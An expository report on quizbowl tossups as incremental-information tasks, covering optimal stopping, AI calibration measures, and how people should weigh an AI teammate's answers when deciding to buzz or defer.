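# Incremental-information tasks and when people should defer to AI

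## What an incremental-information task measures

In an incremental-information task, evidence arrives piece by piece, the person may answer at any step, and waiting has a disadvantage. Quizbowl, a team trivia game played at American schools and universities, is an example. A person with an AI adviser must also decide whether to accept the AI's answer and, if so, after how much evidence.

A tossup is a quizbowl question that players can interrupt. A moderator reads out a series of clues to one answer, the most obscure first, and any player may press a buzzer ("buzz") to stop the reading and answer. *GRACE*, a benchmark of AI confidence (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), includes a tossup whose answer is Van Gogh's self-portraits. The first clue, which few players will know, is that Diemut Strebe used genetic samples from a man's great-great-grandnephew to clone something missing from one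 of the works. The second describes a Japanese print on a yellow wall behind a man in a fur-brimmed hat, and the third a man in a straw hat on the back of *The Potato Peeler*. The next clues describe a blue-green suit against a swirling background and a red-bearded sitter in a picture dedicated to Gauguin. By then, many museum-goers would know the answer. In the last sentence, the moderator asks directly for a Dutch artist's pictures of himself with a bandaged ear.

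GPT-4o, an OpenAI model playing against a team of people, buzzed in around the second clue, answered "Rodin statues", and lost 5 points. The team buzzed in later with the right answer and earned 10.

The model can also play on the people's own team. Suppose it proposes Rodin after the second clue, and its teammate has only a vague sense that a print on a wall sounds more like a painting than a sculpture. Taking the answer wins 10 points if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. Waiting might bring a clue that the player recognises or that changes the model's answer, but the other team could answer first. The player is also badly placed to check the model, because nearly everyone is uncertain early in a tossup, and Sung and colleagues note that uncertain people are less likely to recognise and override a confident error.

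### The rules, and what they have to include

Under the Academic Competition Federation's rules (ACF, 2024), a match has twenty tossups, each worth 10 points and open to a buzz until five seconds after the reading ends. Under PACE's *Concise Rules of Tossup/Bonus Quizbowl*, teammates may not confer during a tossup, and a correct answer also earns the team a bonus question. Many formats take away 5 points for a wrong answer given before the reading ends, which players call a "neg". In the QANTA competition, people and computers play on the same teams. Under its *Human Rules* (2026), a wrong first buzz also locks the whole team out of the tossup. The other team then hears the rest and can answer without risk.

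These numbers determine how sure a player must be for a buzz to break even. With probability $p$ of being right, the expected gain is $10p - 5(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 1/3$. QANTA gives roughly that figure for the case where the opponent might still miss. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, point out that a wrong buzz may also let the opponent score 10 points. If the opponent is certain to do so, a wrong buzz worsens the player's margin by 15 points compared with a tossup that nobody answers, and the break-even probability rises to 60%. A player should not necessarily buzz on reaching either threshold, because waiting for another clue may be worth more than answering now. A stopping rule, which determines when to answer and when to wait, has to account for the value of waiting.

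The definition has three parts: evidence that arrives in steps, freedom to answer at any step, and a disadvantage to waiting. Games that lack one of them show why all three are needed. On the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the buzzers don't work until the host has finished reading, and a contestant who presses too soon loses a fraction of a second. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) calls those buzzers a gimmick for good television. Several contestants may know the answer by the end of the clue, and whoever presses fastest gets to give it. If waiting had no disadvantage, a sensible player would always hear the whole question, and a tossup would be an ordinary quiz question with a long preamble.

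Waiting can reduce a player's score even if no opponent answers first. PACE's *Game Format Summary* describes a format that awards 20 points for a correct answer early in a tossup and 10 afterwards. A wrong interruption loses no points, though the team is still locked out, so the 5-point penalty is not essential to the task. The penalty does change the threshold, the strength of evidence at which a player stops and answers, so comparisons of buzzes across tournaments need to account for the scoring.

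Clinical triage and forecasting have the same structure. In triage, a nurse or doctor can act on a patient's first signs or wait for another test, but the patient may get worse during the wait. In forecasting, news about an event builds up until the event happens, and a correct forecast is worth more the earlier it is made.

### Where the format came from

Quizbowl descends from *College Bowl*, which went on American radio in 1953. Boyd-Graber, Satinoff and colleagues brought it into computer science in *Besting the Quiz Master* (2012). They treated it as "incremental classification" and collected data by letting people play online. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger recall that the site came down after two weeks, but players liked it enough to copy the code and run their own version. Rodriguez and colleagues later assembled more than 100,000 tossups and, after filtering, 3.9 million records of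 plays, most of which came from the players' version.

Rodriguez and colleagues made two arguments for the format. One is that interruptible questions separate players better. If two people answer only at the end of the Van Gogh tossup, both will probably get it right, so the question doesn't separate them. If they can interrupt, the one who knows about Strebe's project answers four sentences earlier. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated how many questions a tester needs to tell two systems apart with 95% confidence. The tester needs about 2,500 if every question discriminates between the systems, and about 15,000 if three quarters are too easy, too hard or faulty. They consider quizbowl close to the ideal because each question can separate players by how early they answer.

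This depends on the clues getting easier, and they may not get easier in the same order for an AI as for a person. Sung and colleagues found that the models they tested did best where a question mentioned a concrete proper noun closely tied to the answer, even on obscure subjects, and struggled with descriptions. A model may be able to answer from the first sentence if it contains a protein name that most human players don't recognize. Writers who want a fair contest have to order the clues from hardest to easiest for both people and AIs.

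The other argument concerns confidence. Unlike an ordinary quiz, which calls for one answer, a tossup requires a player to decide after every word whether to buzz, and the player can only decide well with an accurate sense of how likely the current best guess is to be right. Rodriguez and colleagues ran into this when they built a machine player. Buzzing as soon as the probability on the top guess passed a fixed level didn't work, because that probability was often higher than the guess's real chance of being correct. So they trained a second model to decide when to buzz, using signs such as the gap between the leading guesses and whether the top guess had just changed.

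The average human player in their records buzzed with 65% of the question shown and was right about 60% of the time. These are hobbyists on a practice site, where the penalty for a wrong early buzz is very small, so tournament players may well be more careful. The two figures have to be read together, because someone who buzzes at 50% of the question with 50% accuracy may know just as much as the average player but have a lower threshold for buzzing. Given this speed–accuracy tradeoff, only a player who is both earlier and more accurate than another has clearly shown more knowledge.

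### What a one-shot test of advice misses

Most studies of how people use AI advice have no clock of this kind. Usually, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 used a sequence like this. Researchers then count how often the final answer matches the advice, or how often people switch to it. For numerical answers, they can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 after being told 60 has a weight of one half. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the set-up to older research on "judges" and "advisors", and notes that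 agreement alone is a poor measure, since the person may already have had the same answer in mind.

None of these measures records when the person came to trust the AI. Suppose an AI's answers are right 40% of the time after the second clue and 90% after the fifth. One player accepts its answer at the second clue, another accepts the same answer at the fifth, and the answer is correct. A count of switches would be the same for both. In a match, the first player would have 10 points and the second may well have lost the tossup to the other team, even though the first took a much bigger risk. If researchers know when each player accepted the answer, they can compare the player's trust with the AI's accuracy at that moment.

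Timing also allows a kind of mistake that can't occur in an untimed test. A player can accept an answer too early, when the next clue would have overturned it, or wait too long for confirmation of an answer that was right all along, a delay that an untimed experiment wouldn't penalize.

The one-shot design does have the advantage of recording what the person thought before the advice came. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on that prior judgment, because it lets researchers calculate how well the best possible combination of person and AI would have done. Tossups often fail to record this judgment, because once an AI has buzzed and missed, its team is out of the question and nobody learns what the people on it would have said. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), who ran tournaments for mixed teams of people and AIs, acknowledge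 this gap in their data in *AI, Take the Wheel*. On the bonus questions, they avoided it by having each team commit to a guess before seeing what its AI teammates proposed.

### Delegation, adoption and two kinds of error

The two halves of that game call for different decisions. In a tossup, the AI can buzz and answer on its own, and its human teammates choose only whether to allow this. Gor and colleagues call this delegation, which means letting an AI act without first seeing its output. A team can refuse by muting the AI, which stops it from buzzing for the rest of the game. In a bonus, people see the AI's answer, confidence and explanation before deciding whether to accept the answer, which is called adoption. A team can sensibly refuse to delegate to an AI and still adopt its answers. A muted AI therefore still gives suggestions on bonuses, since an AI that buzzes at the wrong time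 may still answer many questions correctly.

The 2026 QANTA rules add an option between leaving a computer free to buzz and muting it. People can buzz on its behalf, choosing the moment while the computer supplies the answer, and they may watch its confidence as the question is read. On bonus questions, a correct part is worth 10 points to a team that does not look at the AI's output and 5 to a team that does. Leaving aside a small reward for abstaining correctly, looking is therefore worthwhile only if it at least doubles the team's chance of being right.

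In this report, deferring means that a person lets an AI's answer stand as their own. Delegation and adoption are both forms of deferring. Machine-learning researchers use "learning to defer" for the opposite arrangement, in which a machine passes a case to a person. This report calls that "handing over" instead, because the machine makes the choice.

People can go wrong about adoption in two directions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possibilities for cases where exactly one of the two, person or AI, starts out right:

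| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person keeps own answer | Person takes the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

If the person and the AI agree from the start, we can't tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance more broadly, as accepting incorrect advice, which would include a person who had no answer and followed bad advice. The narrower definition in the table isolates the harm the AI did, but it fits the start of a tossup poorly because a player at the second clue often has no answer to give up.

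The rates also depend on their denominators. Gor and colleagues define under-reliance as the probability that a team sticks with its first answer when that answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in the AIs' output. Over-reliance is the probability that a team switches when its first answer was right and at least one AI was wrong. Suppose a player with a single AI faces 30 cases that meet the first condition and sticks in 3, then faces 10 that meet the second and switches in 2. The player's under-reliance rate is 10% and over-reliance rate is 20%, even though the player made three under-reliance errors and only two over-reliance errors.

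### Calibration

Whether to trust an early answer depends heavily on whether its stated confidence is calibrated. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers given at 70%, for example, about 70% should be correct. In one of the tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, a tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it. But even a perfectly calibrated player gets about one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, so one miss is little evidence of poor calibration, and measuring calibration takes many answers.

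The usual summary is expected calibration error. Following the version in Sung and colleagues, sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, and in each bin $m$ compare the number of correct answers, $k_m$, with the sum of the stated confidences, $s_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{|k_1 - s_1| + |k_2 - s_2| + \dots + |k_{10} - s_{10}|}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers. If one bin holds ten answers at 90% confidence, we expect nine to be correct. If six are correct, the gap is 3. If a second bin holds ten answers at 30% confidence and three are correct, its gap is zero. The error over all twenty answers is then 3/20, or 0.15.

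The Brier score is the average of $(c - g)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence in an answer and $g$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. Lower is again better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one, like the Willy Wonka buzz, would score 0.81. The average for the twenty answers above is 0.27. Sung and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its confidence on partly revealed questions and got a Brier score of 0.274 and a calibration error of 0.259. The much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct scored 0.716 and 0.784. Both models are old now, but Mistral's results still illustrate very bad calibration, with confidence and accuracy about 78 percentage points apart.

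Two AIs can have the same calibration error but different Brier scores, and the difference matters to someone deciding when to buzz. An AI that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero. So does one that gives half its answers 90% and the rest 10%, and is right 90% and 10% of the time respectively. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09. Only the second AI's confidence helps its teammates choose which answers to take.

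Both measures pool answers from every stage of the question, so they can hide a problem specific to incremental tasks. Suppose an AI states 70% confidence on ten early answers, four of them right, and on ten late answers, all of them right. It is correct on 14 of 20 answers, or 70%, so its calibration error is zero. But under the +10/−5 rule, a player who trusted the 70% figure early on would expect to gain 5.5 points per buzz on average and would actually gain 1.

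## Optimal stopping with and without an AI's answer

Even a player with perfectly calibrated confidence has to decide how confident to be before answering. The first exact solution to a problem of this kind arose from weapons testing in the Second World War. A US Navy captain complained that fixed-length firing trials were wasteful, because an experienced officer could often tell after a few hundred rounds whether a new method was better or worse than the old one. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, of Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, couldn't work out when to stop such a trial, so they asked the statistician Abraham Wald. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presents Wald's solution, the sequential probability ratio test.

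### Wald's test

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, which are equally likely at the start. Each clue points to the right answer with probability 0.7, independently of the other clues. A clue that points to X therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, meaning it is 7/3 times as probable if X is right as if Y is right. The ratios of independent clues multiply, so their logarithms add. The person keeps a running total, adding $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$ for each clue that points to X and subtracting 0.85 for each that points to Y, and answers when the total reaches an upper or a lower bound. Psychologists' evidence-accumulation models of response times use the same kind of running total.

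The bounds follow from the error rates that the person will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of answering X when Y is right, and $\beta$ the probability of answering Y when X is right. Let $A$ be the likelihood ratio at which the person answers X. Every sequence of clues that ends in the answer X is then at least $A$ times as probable if X is right as it is if Y is right. Adding up all of those sequences gives

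$$1-\beta \ge A\alpha, \quad \text{so} \quad A \le \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Wald used $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ as the upper bound and, by a symmetric argument, $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ as the lower bound. If the person accepts a 5% chance of each error, the bounds are 19 and 1/19, or ±2.94 in natural logarithms. Because X and Y were equally likely at the start, a likelihood ratio of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

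These bounds would be exact if the total always landed on one of them, but it usually jumps past. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that Wald's bounds therefore guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than $\alpha + \beta$, so one of the rates can exceed its target. In the example, the total moves in steps of 0.85 and can't equal 2.94. When X leads by three clues, the total is 2.54, or 92.7% confidence, and when X leads by four, it is 3.39, or 96.7%. A person who insists on 95% has to wait for a lead of four.

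The person is then right with probability $1/(1 + (3/7)^4)$, or 96.7%. Counting clues for the right answer as positive, the final lead is +4 in 96.7% of cases and −4 in the rest, so it averages 3.74. Each clue adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the lead on average, so the average wait is 3.74/0.4, or about 9.3 clues. But about a quarter of runs end at the fourth clue, and a fifth are still undecided after the twelfth.

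Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test can need fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who decided in advance to see a fixed number of clues and go with the majority would need 19 to be right 96.7% of the time, about twice the average for Wald's test. Wald's test can sometimes take more than 19 clues, since the theorem concerns averages. The theorem also assumes that the person knows how reliable the clues are and that their reliability stays the same, which isn't true of a tossup.

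The theorem doesn't tell the person which error rates to accept. That depends on what waiting costs. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, treat exactly this two-answer case and prove that for every cost per clue there is a lead at which it is best to stop. Applying their formulas to a question that earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 5 for a wrong one gives the following thresholds:

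| Lead at which the person answers | Chance of being right | Average number of clues | Cost per clue at which this lead is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 0.89 to 3 points |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 0.42 to 0.89 points |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 0.21 to 0.42 points |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 0.10 to 0.21 points |

So a 95% threshold makes sense only if another clue lowers the score by about a fifth of a point or less. If a clue lowers it by a whole point, the person should answer after the first one, at 70%.

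### The value of waiting

In general, a person should stop when the payoff from answering now exceeds the continuation value, which is the expected payoff of waiting for at least one more piece of evidence. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, state the rule in terms of costs and compute it by working backwards. At the last step there is nothing left to wait for, so the person answers. One step earlier, the person considers each clue that might come next, takes the better of answering and waiting in each case, and averages over the cases. If $S(p)$ is the payoff from answering at confidence $p$, and $k$ is the cost of one more clue, the continuation value at step $t$ is

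$$V_t(p_t) = E\big[\max\{S(p_{t+1}),\, V_{t+1}(p_{t+1})\}\big] - k.$$

A person deciding whether to wait needs to look more than one clue ahead, because the next clue may be worthless alone but useful with a later one. Suppose the person has seen one clue, which points to X. Answering now at 70% confidence has an expected payoff of 15 × 0.7 − 5 = 5.5 points. There is a 58% chance that the next clue agrees, which would raise confidence in X to 84.5%. Otherwise, confidence falls to 50%. The average payoff after that clue is still 5.5, because even if the clues disagree, switching to Y is no better than staying with X. If two more clues are available, the second can break a tie, and the expected payoff rises to 6.76 before costs.

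A deadline reduces the continuation value because it leaves less time for further clues and because waiting risks missing it. Frazier and Yu prove that the best threshold then falls over time. Their proof also covers uncertain deadlines, as long as the chance of running out of time at the next step doesn't shrink as the question goes on. At the last opportunity, the person should answer at any level of confidence. This assumes that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing between the two answers. If missing it is better than guessing, an unsure person may prefer to run out of time, and the threshold can rise.

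A rival who might answer first acts as an uncertain deadline. If the rival is equally likely to buzz at every clue, the threshold is lower than it would be without a rival but stays constant, since the person faces the same risk at each step. If the rival becomes more likely to buzz as the clues get easier, as one would expect in a tossup, the threshold falls over time. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) shows that the best threshold may instead rise if the harm from waiting falls quickly enough. In quizbowl, that harm drops abruptly when the other team buzzes wrongly and is locked out.

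### Thresholds for a buzz

On a tossup worth +10 and −5, a buzz at confidence $p$ has an expected payoff of $15p - 5$. Buzzing beats waiting when

$$p > \frac{5 + V}{15},$$

where $V$ is the continuation value in points. If waiting is worth nothing, the threshold is 1/3, the break-even figure for a buzz. If waiting is worth 5 points, it is 2/3. A player who was certain to get the tossup later would have a $V$ of 10 and should never risk a buzz now.

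The AI in the earlier example is right 40% of the time after the second clue and 90% after the fifth. A buzz at the second clue is worth 1 point on average, and one at the fifth is worth 8.5 if the tossup is still open. Waiting for the fifth clue is better unless the chance that the tossup stays open is below 12%. If that chance is 50%, $V$ is at least 4.25 and the threshold at the second clue is at least 62%. The AI's 40% accuracy at that clue is well below this threshold, though above the break-even figure. $V$ also depends on $p$, because a player who already has a good guess can expect more from waiting than one with no idea.

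The end of a tossup is unusual because a wrong answer carries no penalty once the reading is over. Suppose no useful clue remains and a rival has probability $h$ of answering correctly before the moderator finishes. If the player has probability $p$ of being right, buzzing now earns $15p - 5$ points on average and waiting for the end earns $10p(1-h)$, so the player should buzz only if $p$ exceeds $1/(1+2h)$. This threshold is 1/2 when $h$ is 1/2, and 1/3 when the rival is sure to answer correctly. With no rival, the player should let the moderator finish and then guess. The −5 rule thus counteracts the usual effect of a deadline until the last word, and only the rival gives an unsure player a reason to interrupt.

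So far, $V$ has counted only the player's own points, but a match is decided by the margin over the other team. A rival can change that margin by scoring after the player's wrong buzz or by answering first while the player waits. If the opponent is certain to score after a wrong buzz, the mistake loses 15 points of margin, and the threshold becomes $(15 + V)/25$. Between two evenly matched teams, waiting may gain or lose 10 points with equal probability, so $V$ is zero and the threshold stays at the break-even figure of 60%. If the opponent is sure to answer correctly at the next clue, $V$ is −10 and the threshold drops to 20%, because the loss from waiting outweighs the added loss from a wrong buzz. Rodriguez and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a player who could foresee an opponent's mistake would hold back and let it happen.

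*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by He He, Jordan Boyd-Graber and Hal Daumé, tested how much this matters. They trained machine players and ran them against records of people's buzzes. One machine buzzed when it was confident enough, regardless of its opponent. Another also received the opponent's average buzz position, error rate and number of questions answered. Against people who usually buzzed in the last quarter of a question, the first machine made early wrong buzzes 38% of the time and averaged −1.97 points, while the second made them 22% of the time and averaged +0.56. Against people who buzzed in the first quarter, both averaged −0.46. The information about opponents helped mainly by teaching the second machine to wait when its opponent was likely to buzz late. It also learned to wait longer once a human opponent had buzzed wrongly and dropped out. However,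 the recorded opponents couldn't respond, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that people in live matches usually adapt to how a machine plays.

All of these thresholds depend on a trustworthy $p$. With one answering model, the fixed-level buzzer that Rodriguez and colleagues tried first scored −9.98, and the trained buzzer that replaced it scored −1.01. A buzzer with perfect information about when the answer was right would have scored 2.19, so most of the loss came from bad timing.

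### Adding an AI's answer

In the earlier two-answer question, suppose that an AI gives an answer before the first clue. It is right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent of the clues. The likelihood ratio of its answer is 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.73. The log-likelihood ratio of one clue is 0.85, so the AI's answer is worth about two clues.

The person still wants 95% confidence. If the AI backs X, the total starts at 1.73, and a lead of two clues for X is now enough to pass 2.94. To overrule the AI, the person needs a lead of six clues for Y, because the first two only cancel out the AI's answer.

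When the AI is right, the person reaches the threshold after 4.9 clues on average and is right 99.5% of the time. When the AI is wrong, they need 11.3 clues and are right 81.7% of the time. Weighting these by 85% and 15% gives an average of 5.9 clues and an accuracy of 96.8%. With the AI's answer, the person needs about three and a half fewer clues but is right about as often, because they keep the same threshold. An experiment that scored only the final answers would show almost no benefit.

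The person also finishes with the AI's wrong answer in 18% of the cases where the AI is wrong, even though they are using the AI correctly. Getting the figure down to zero would mean checking every answer for so long that the AI saved no time. So finding that people sometimes follow bad advice isn't enough to show that they trust the AI too much. A study also has to compare their rate with the rate that the best stopping rule would produce.

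The next table adds two cases in which the AI is much less reliable:

| How often the AI is right | How often the person thinks it is right | Accuracy | Average number of clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 85% | 85% | 96.8% | 5.9 |
| 60% | 85% | 92.4% | 7.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 95.1% | 7.6 |

A person who overrates the 60% AI accepts its answer once it leads by two clues, believing the answer is 96.9% likely to be right when the actual probability is 89.1%. Overrating the AI also saves almost no time compared with trusting it correctly. The person accepts its right answers sooner, but 40% of its answers are wrong, and those take more than eleven clues on average to settle.

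Someone who makes the opposite mistake and ignores the 85% AI gets the results in the first row. They are nearly as accurate but wait for three and a half more clues. With this stopping rule, underrating the AI causes delay rather than the errors that come from overrating it.

If the AI were right more than 95% of the time, the person could stop at once, because the AI's answer alone would pass the threshold. The person's clues would then be worth reading only if the stakes justified a higher threshold. The example also keeps the price and supply of clues fixed, whereas models of costly search after advice let the person choose how much more evidence to look for.

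### When the AI has read the same clues

The saving depends on the AI's errors being independent of the clues. In a tossup, the AI hears the same question as its teammates, so part of what it knows is already in their total. What counts is how much more probable the AI's answer is under X than under Y, *given the clues that the person has already counted*:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{AI backs X} \mid \text{X is right, clues so far})}{P(\text{AI backs X} \mid \text{Y is right, clues so far})}.$$

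If an AI backs whichever answer is ahead on the clues so far, anyone who has counted the clues already knows what it will answer, so both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is zero. The AI may still have an excellent record. When one answer leads by two clues, that answer is right 84.5% of the time, and so is the AI. A person who knows the record but not where it comes from may treat the AI's agreement as an independent answer with the same accuracy, and add two clues' worth of evidence.

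Because of this double counting, the person stops at a lead of two instead of four, after 3.4 clues on average. They feel 96.9% sure but are right 84.5% of the time. They would have done exactly as well with no AI and a much lower threshold. This can happen even if the AI's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the error lies in how the person combines it with their own evidence.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time the AI repeats whatever the clues favour, and half the time it gives an independent answer that is right 85% of the time, and the person can't tell which. Its answer is then more informative when it disagrees with the clues. If it agrees, the likelihood ratio is 0.925/0.575, or 1.61, so its answer is worth a little over half a clue. If it disagrees, it can't have been repeating the clues, so its answer is worth the full two clues.

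People can also double count an AI's answer when it is repeated over time. An AI may display an updated answer after every sentence of a tossup, and seeing the same answer three times in a row can feel like three confirmations. If a person counts one 85% answer as two independent ones, their confidence rises to 97%, past the 95% threshold, before any clue has arrived.

The same arithmetic applies to a team with two AIs. If both are right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their agreement justifies 97% confidence. If one always copies the other, it justifies only 85%. Rodriguez and colleagues compared BERT, a neural language model, with a search system that matched keywords, and found that by the end of a question the two were mostly right and wrong on the same questions. On one test question, about a title whose holder commissioned miniatures for *Tales of a Parrot*, all five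 of their models answered "Mughal Emperors" after the first sentence, normally the hardest point to answer, because a training question had used nearly the same wording. Their agreement was hardly more evidence than one model's answer. These systems are much weaker than current ones, so the amount of overlap may have changed, but AIs that learn from the same text still have a common source of error.

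### How well people stop on their own

The calculations above describe an ideal person. To judge how people respond to an AI, researchers also need to know how well those people stop without one, since someone who waits too long with an AI might do the same alone.

The most famous test is the secretary problem. A person sees candidates one at a time in random order, has to accept or reject each on the spot, and wins only by choosing the best of all. If the person can compare the candidates only with each other, the best strategy for a long list is to reject the first 37% and then take the next one that beats them all. This strategy wins about 37% of the time. Unlike a tossup clue, each candidate is an option that disappears once rejected, but in both tasks the person must choose between taking what is there and waiting for something better.

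Goldstein, Suri and colleagues (2017), in *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*, turned the secretary problem into an online game and recorded 48,336 games by 6,537 players. Each game had 7 or 15 boxes of money, and players won by stopping at the box with the most. The amounts came from the same distribution in every game, so players could learn what counted as a lot. Someone who knew the distribution and played perfectly would win 62% of the 7-box games and 60% of the 15-box games. Such a player should stop only at a box that beats every earlier one and exceeds a threshold, which falls as the boxes run out. The threshold is the 88th percentile with seven boxes left, including the one just opened, and the median with two left.

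In their first games, players stopped about a quarter of the time at boxes below the ideal threshold, and no more than three quarters of the time at boxes above it. Within a few games, their thresholds were close to ideal and their win rates were 5 to 10 percentage points below the maximum. Errors of stopping too late fell fastest. Players who had won their first game by luck, after stopping at the wrong time, tended to repeat the mistake in the second game, but this effect was gone by the fifth.

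Earlier experiments had found no such learning. Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to the design of those studies, which either told people the distribution beforehand or prevented them from learning it. The players in the dictator game were volunteers who came from blogs and could quit at any time, but the improvement also appeared among those who played at least seven games. They also had unusually good feedback, because the site showed them the contents of every box after each game. People learning when to trust an AI often get much less feedback, because after an early buzz they may never find out what the AI would have answered three clues later.

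When evidence has an explicit price, people respond too weakly to that price. In *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment*, healthy volunteers bought fewer samples when samples cost more, but they still bought too many when samples were expensive and too few when they were cheap. *Active information sampling in health and disease*, a review, reports errors in both directions across different tasks. In one early study, people watched a light go on or off to work out the underlying probabilities and collected more evidence than an ideal observer would. The usual explanation was that each observation changed their beliefs too little. In other tasks, including one where people drew cards from different decks, they stopped too soon. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* suggests that people also err because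 they misjudge the options still to come, which makes their continuation value wrong.

It's less clear whether people lower their thresholds as time runs out. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) describes an experiment in which people had to detect a canoe's movement. The best threshold was flat for most of a trial and then dropped quickly. Models with a changing threshold fitted every participant better than models with a constant one. The paper also cites a 2015 study in which constant thresholds fitted most people better, and suggests that very fast decisions may leave no time for a threshold to fall. If so, the slower pace of a tossup ought to give players a better chance to lower their thresholds.

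Competition has a clearer effect. In *Rivals in the dark*, Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues (2014) had people sample uncertain options before choosing one, either alone or against a rival who could take the better option first. People with a rival searched far less. In simulations, searching very little was a good strategy when rivals were likely to choose quickly, or when people didn't know how long their rivals would search. A player who accepts an AI's answer after two clues in a match may therefore be reacting to the other team, and might have waited for more evidence from the same AI if playing alone.

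## Theory of how advice changes the search for evidence

In the stopping problems so far, clues came at a fixed price and the person chose only when to stop. Many people who get AI advice can also choose what to look for and how hard to look. A doctor who sees an AI's risk score might order a scan, reread the patient's notes, or do neither. The score gives the doctor a better starting point, but the doctor may also skip a test because of it, and that test might have changed the treatment. If the test would have improved the decision more than the score did, accurate advice makes the final decision worse on average.

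Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, work out when this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, the world is in one of several states, such as different illnesses, and the person starts with a probability for each. The AI gives its advice for free. The person updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, buys as much further evidence as seems worthwhile, and then acts.

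The person can buy any kind of test, and its price is the amount by which it reduces their uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_x \mu(x)\ln \mu(x),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the probability of state $x$. Entropy is zero when the person is certain. Settling for sure which of two equally likely illnesses a patient has costs 0.69, and confirming one that is already 90% likely costs 0.33.

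The person searches to maximize the payoff minus the effort of searching, but Chen and colleagues score only decision quality, the payoff of the final action. They leave out effort because, they argue, the searcher often bears it privately and an outside evaluator can't see it. This measure suits medicine, where the patient cares more about the treatment than about how long the doctor spent on it. It suits quizbowl less well, because a team that waits too long loses the points itself.

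### The convexity criterion

Let $G(\mu)$ be the decision quality that a person reaches when they start from belief $\mu$ and search in the way that is best for them. Suppose the AI gives message $y$ with probability $\alpha_y$, and that this message moves the person's belief from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_y$. The new beliefs must average out to the old one, because otherwise the person could predict which way the advice would move them. The advice never lowers average quality if

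$$\sum_y \alpha_y\, G(\mu_y) \;\ge\; G\Big(\sum_y \alpha_y\, \mu_y\Big) = G(\mu_0).$$

This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds for every AI and every starting belief exactly when $G$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If $G$ is not convex, the line between some two points passes below the graph at a belief in between. An AI whose two messages lead to the beliefs at the ends of that line then lowers quality for a person who starts at the belief in between.

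With only two states, $G$ is always convex. Take a question with two equally likely answers, worth 10 points if right and −5 if wrong, and suppose searching is worth the effort until one answer reaches 90% probability. Without an AI, the person averages 8.5 points, not counting the effort of searching. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the person searches less but still stops at 90% and averages 8.5. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the person doesn't search at all and averages 9.25.

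The general proof is similar. A belief about two states is a single number $p$. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in $p$, so quality without search is the highest of these lines at each $p$ and is therefore convex. Where search is worthwhile, the person continues until $p$ reaches a lower or an upper stopping point, much as in Wald's test, so average quality lies on the straight line between the curve's heights at those two points. Replacing part of a convex curve with a straight line between two points on it leaves the curve convex.

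The proof depends on the person being able to gather any amount of evidence, including a fraction of a clue. When evidence came only in whole clues, an AI that was right 60% of the time slightly lowered accuracy even when the person trusted it the right amount. This happened because a person working alone had to overshoot the 95% target, while a person with the AI could stop closer to it.

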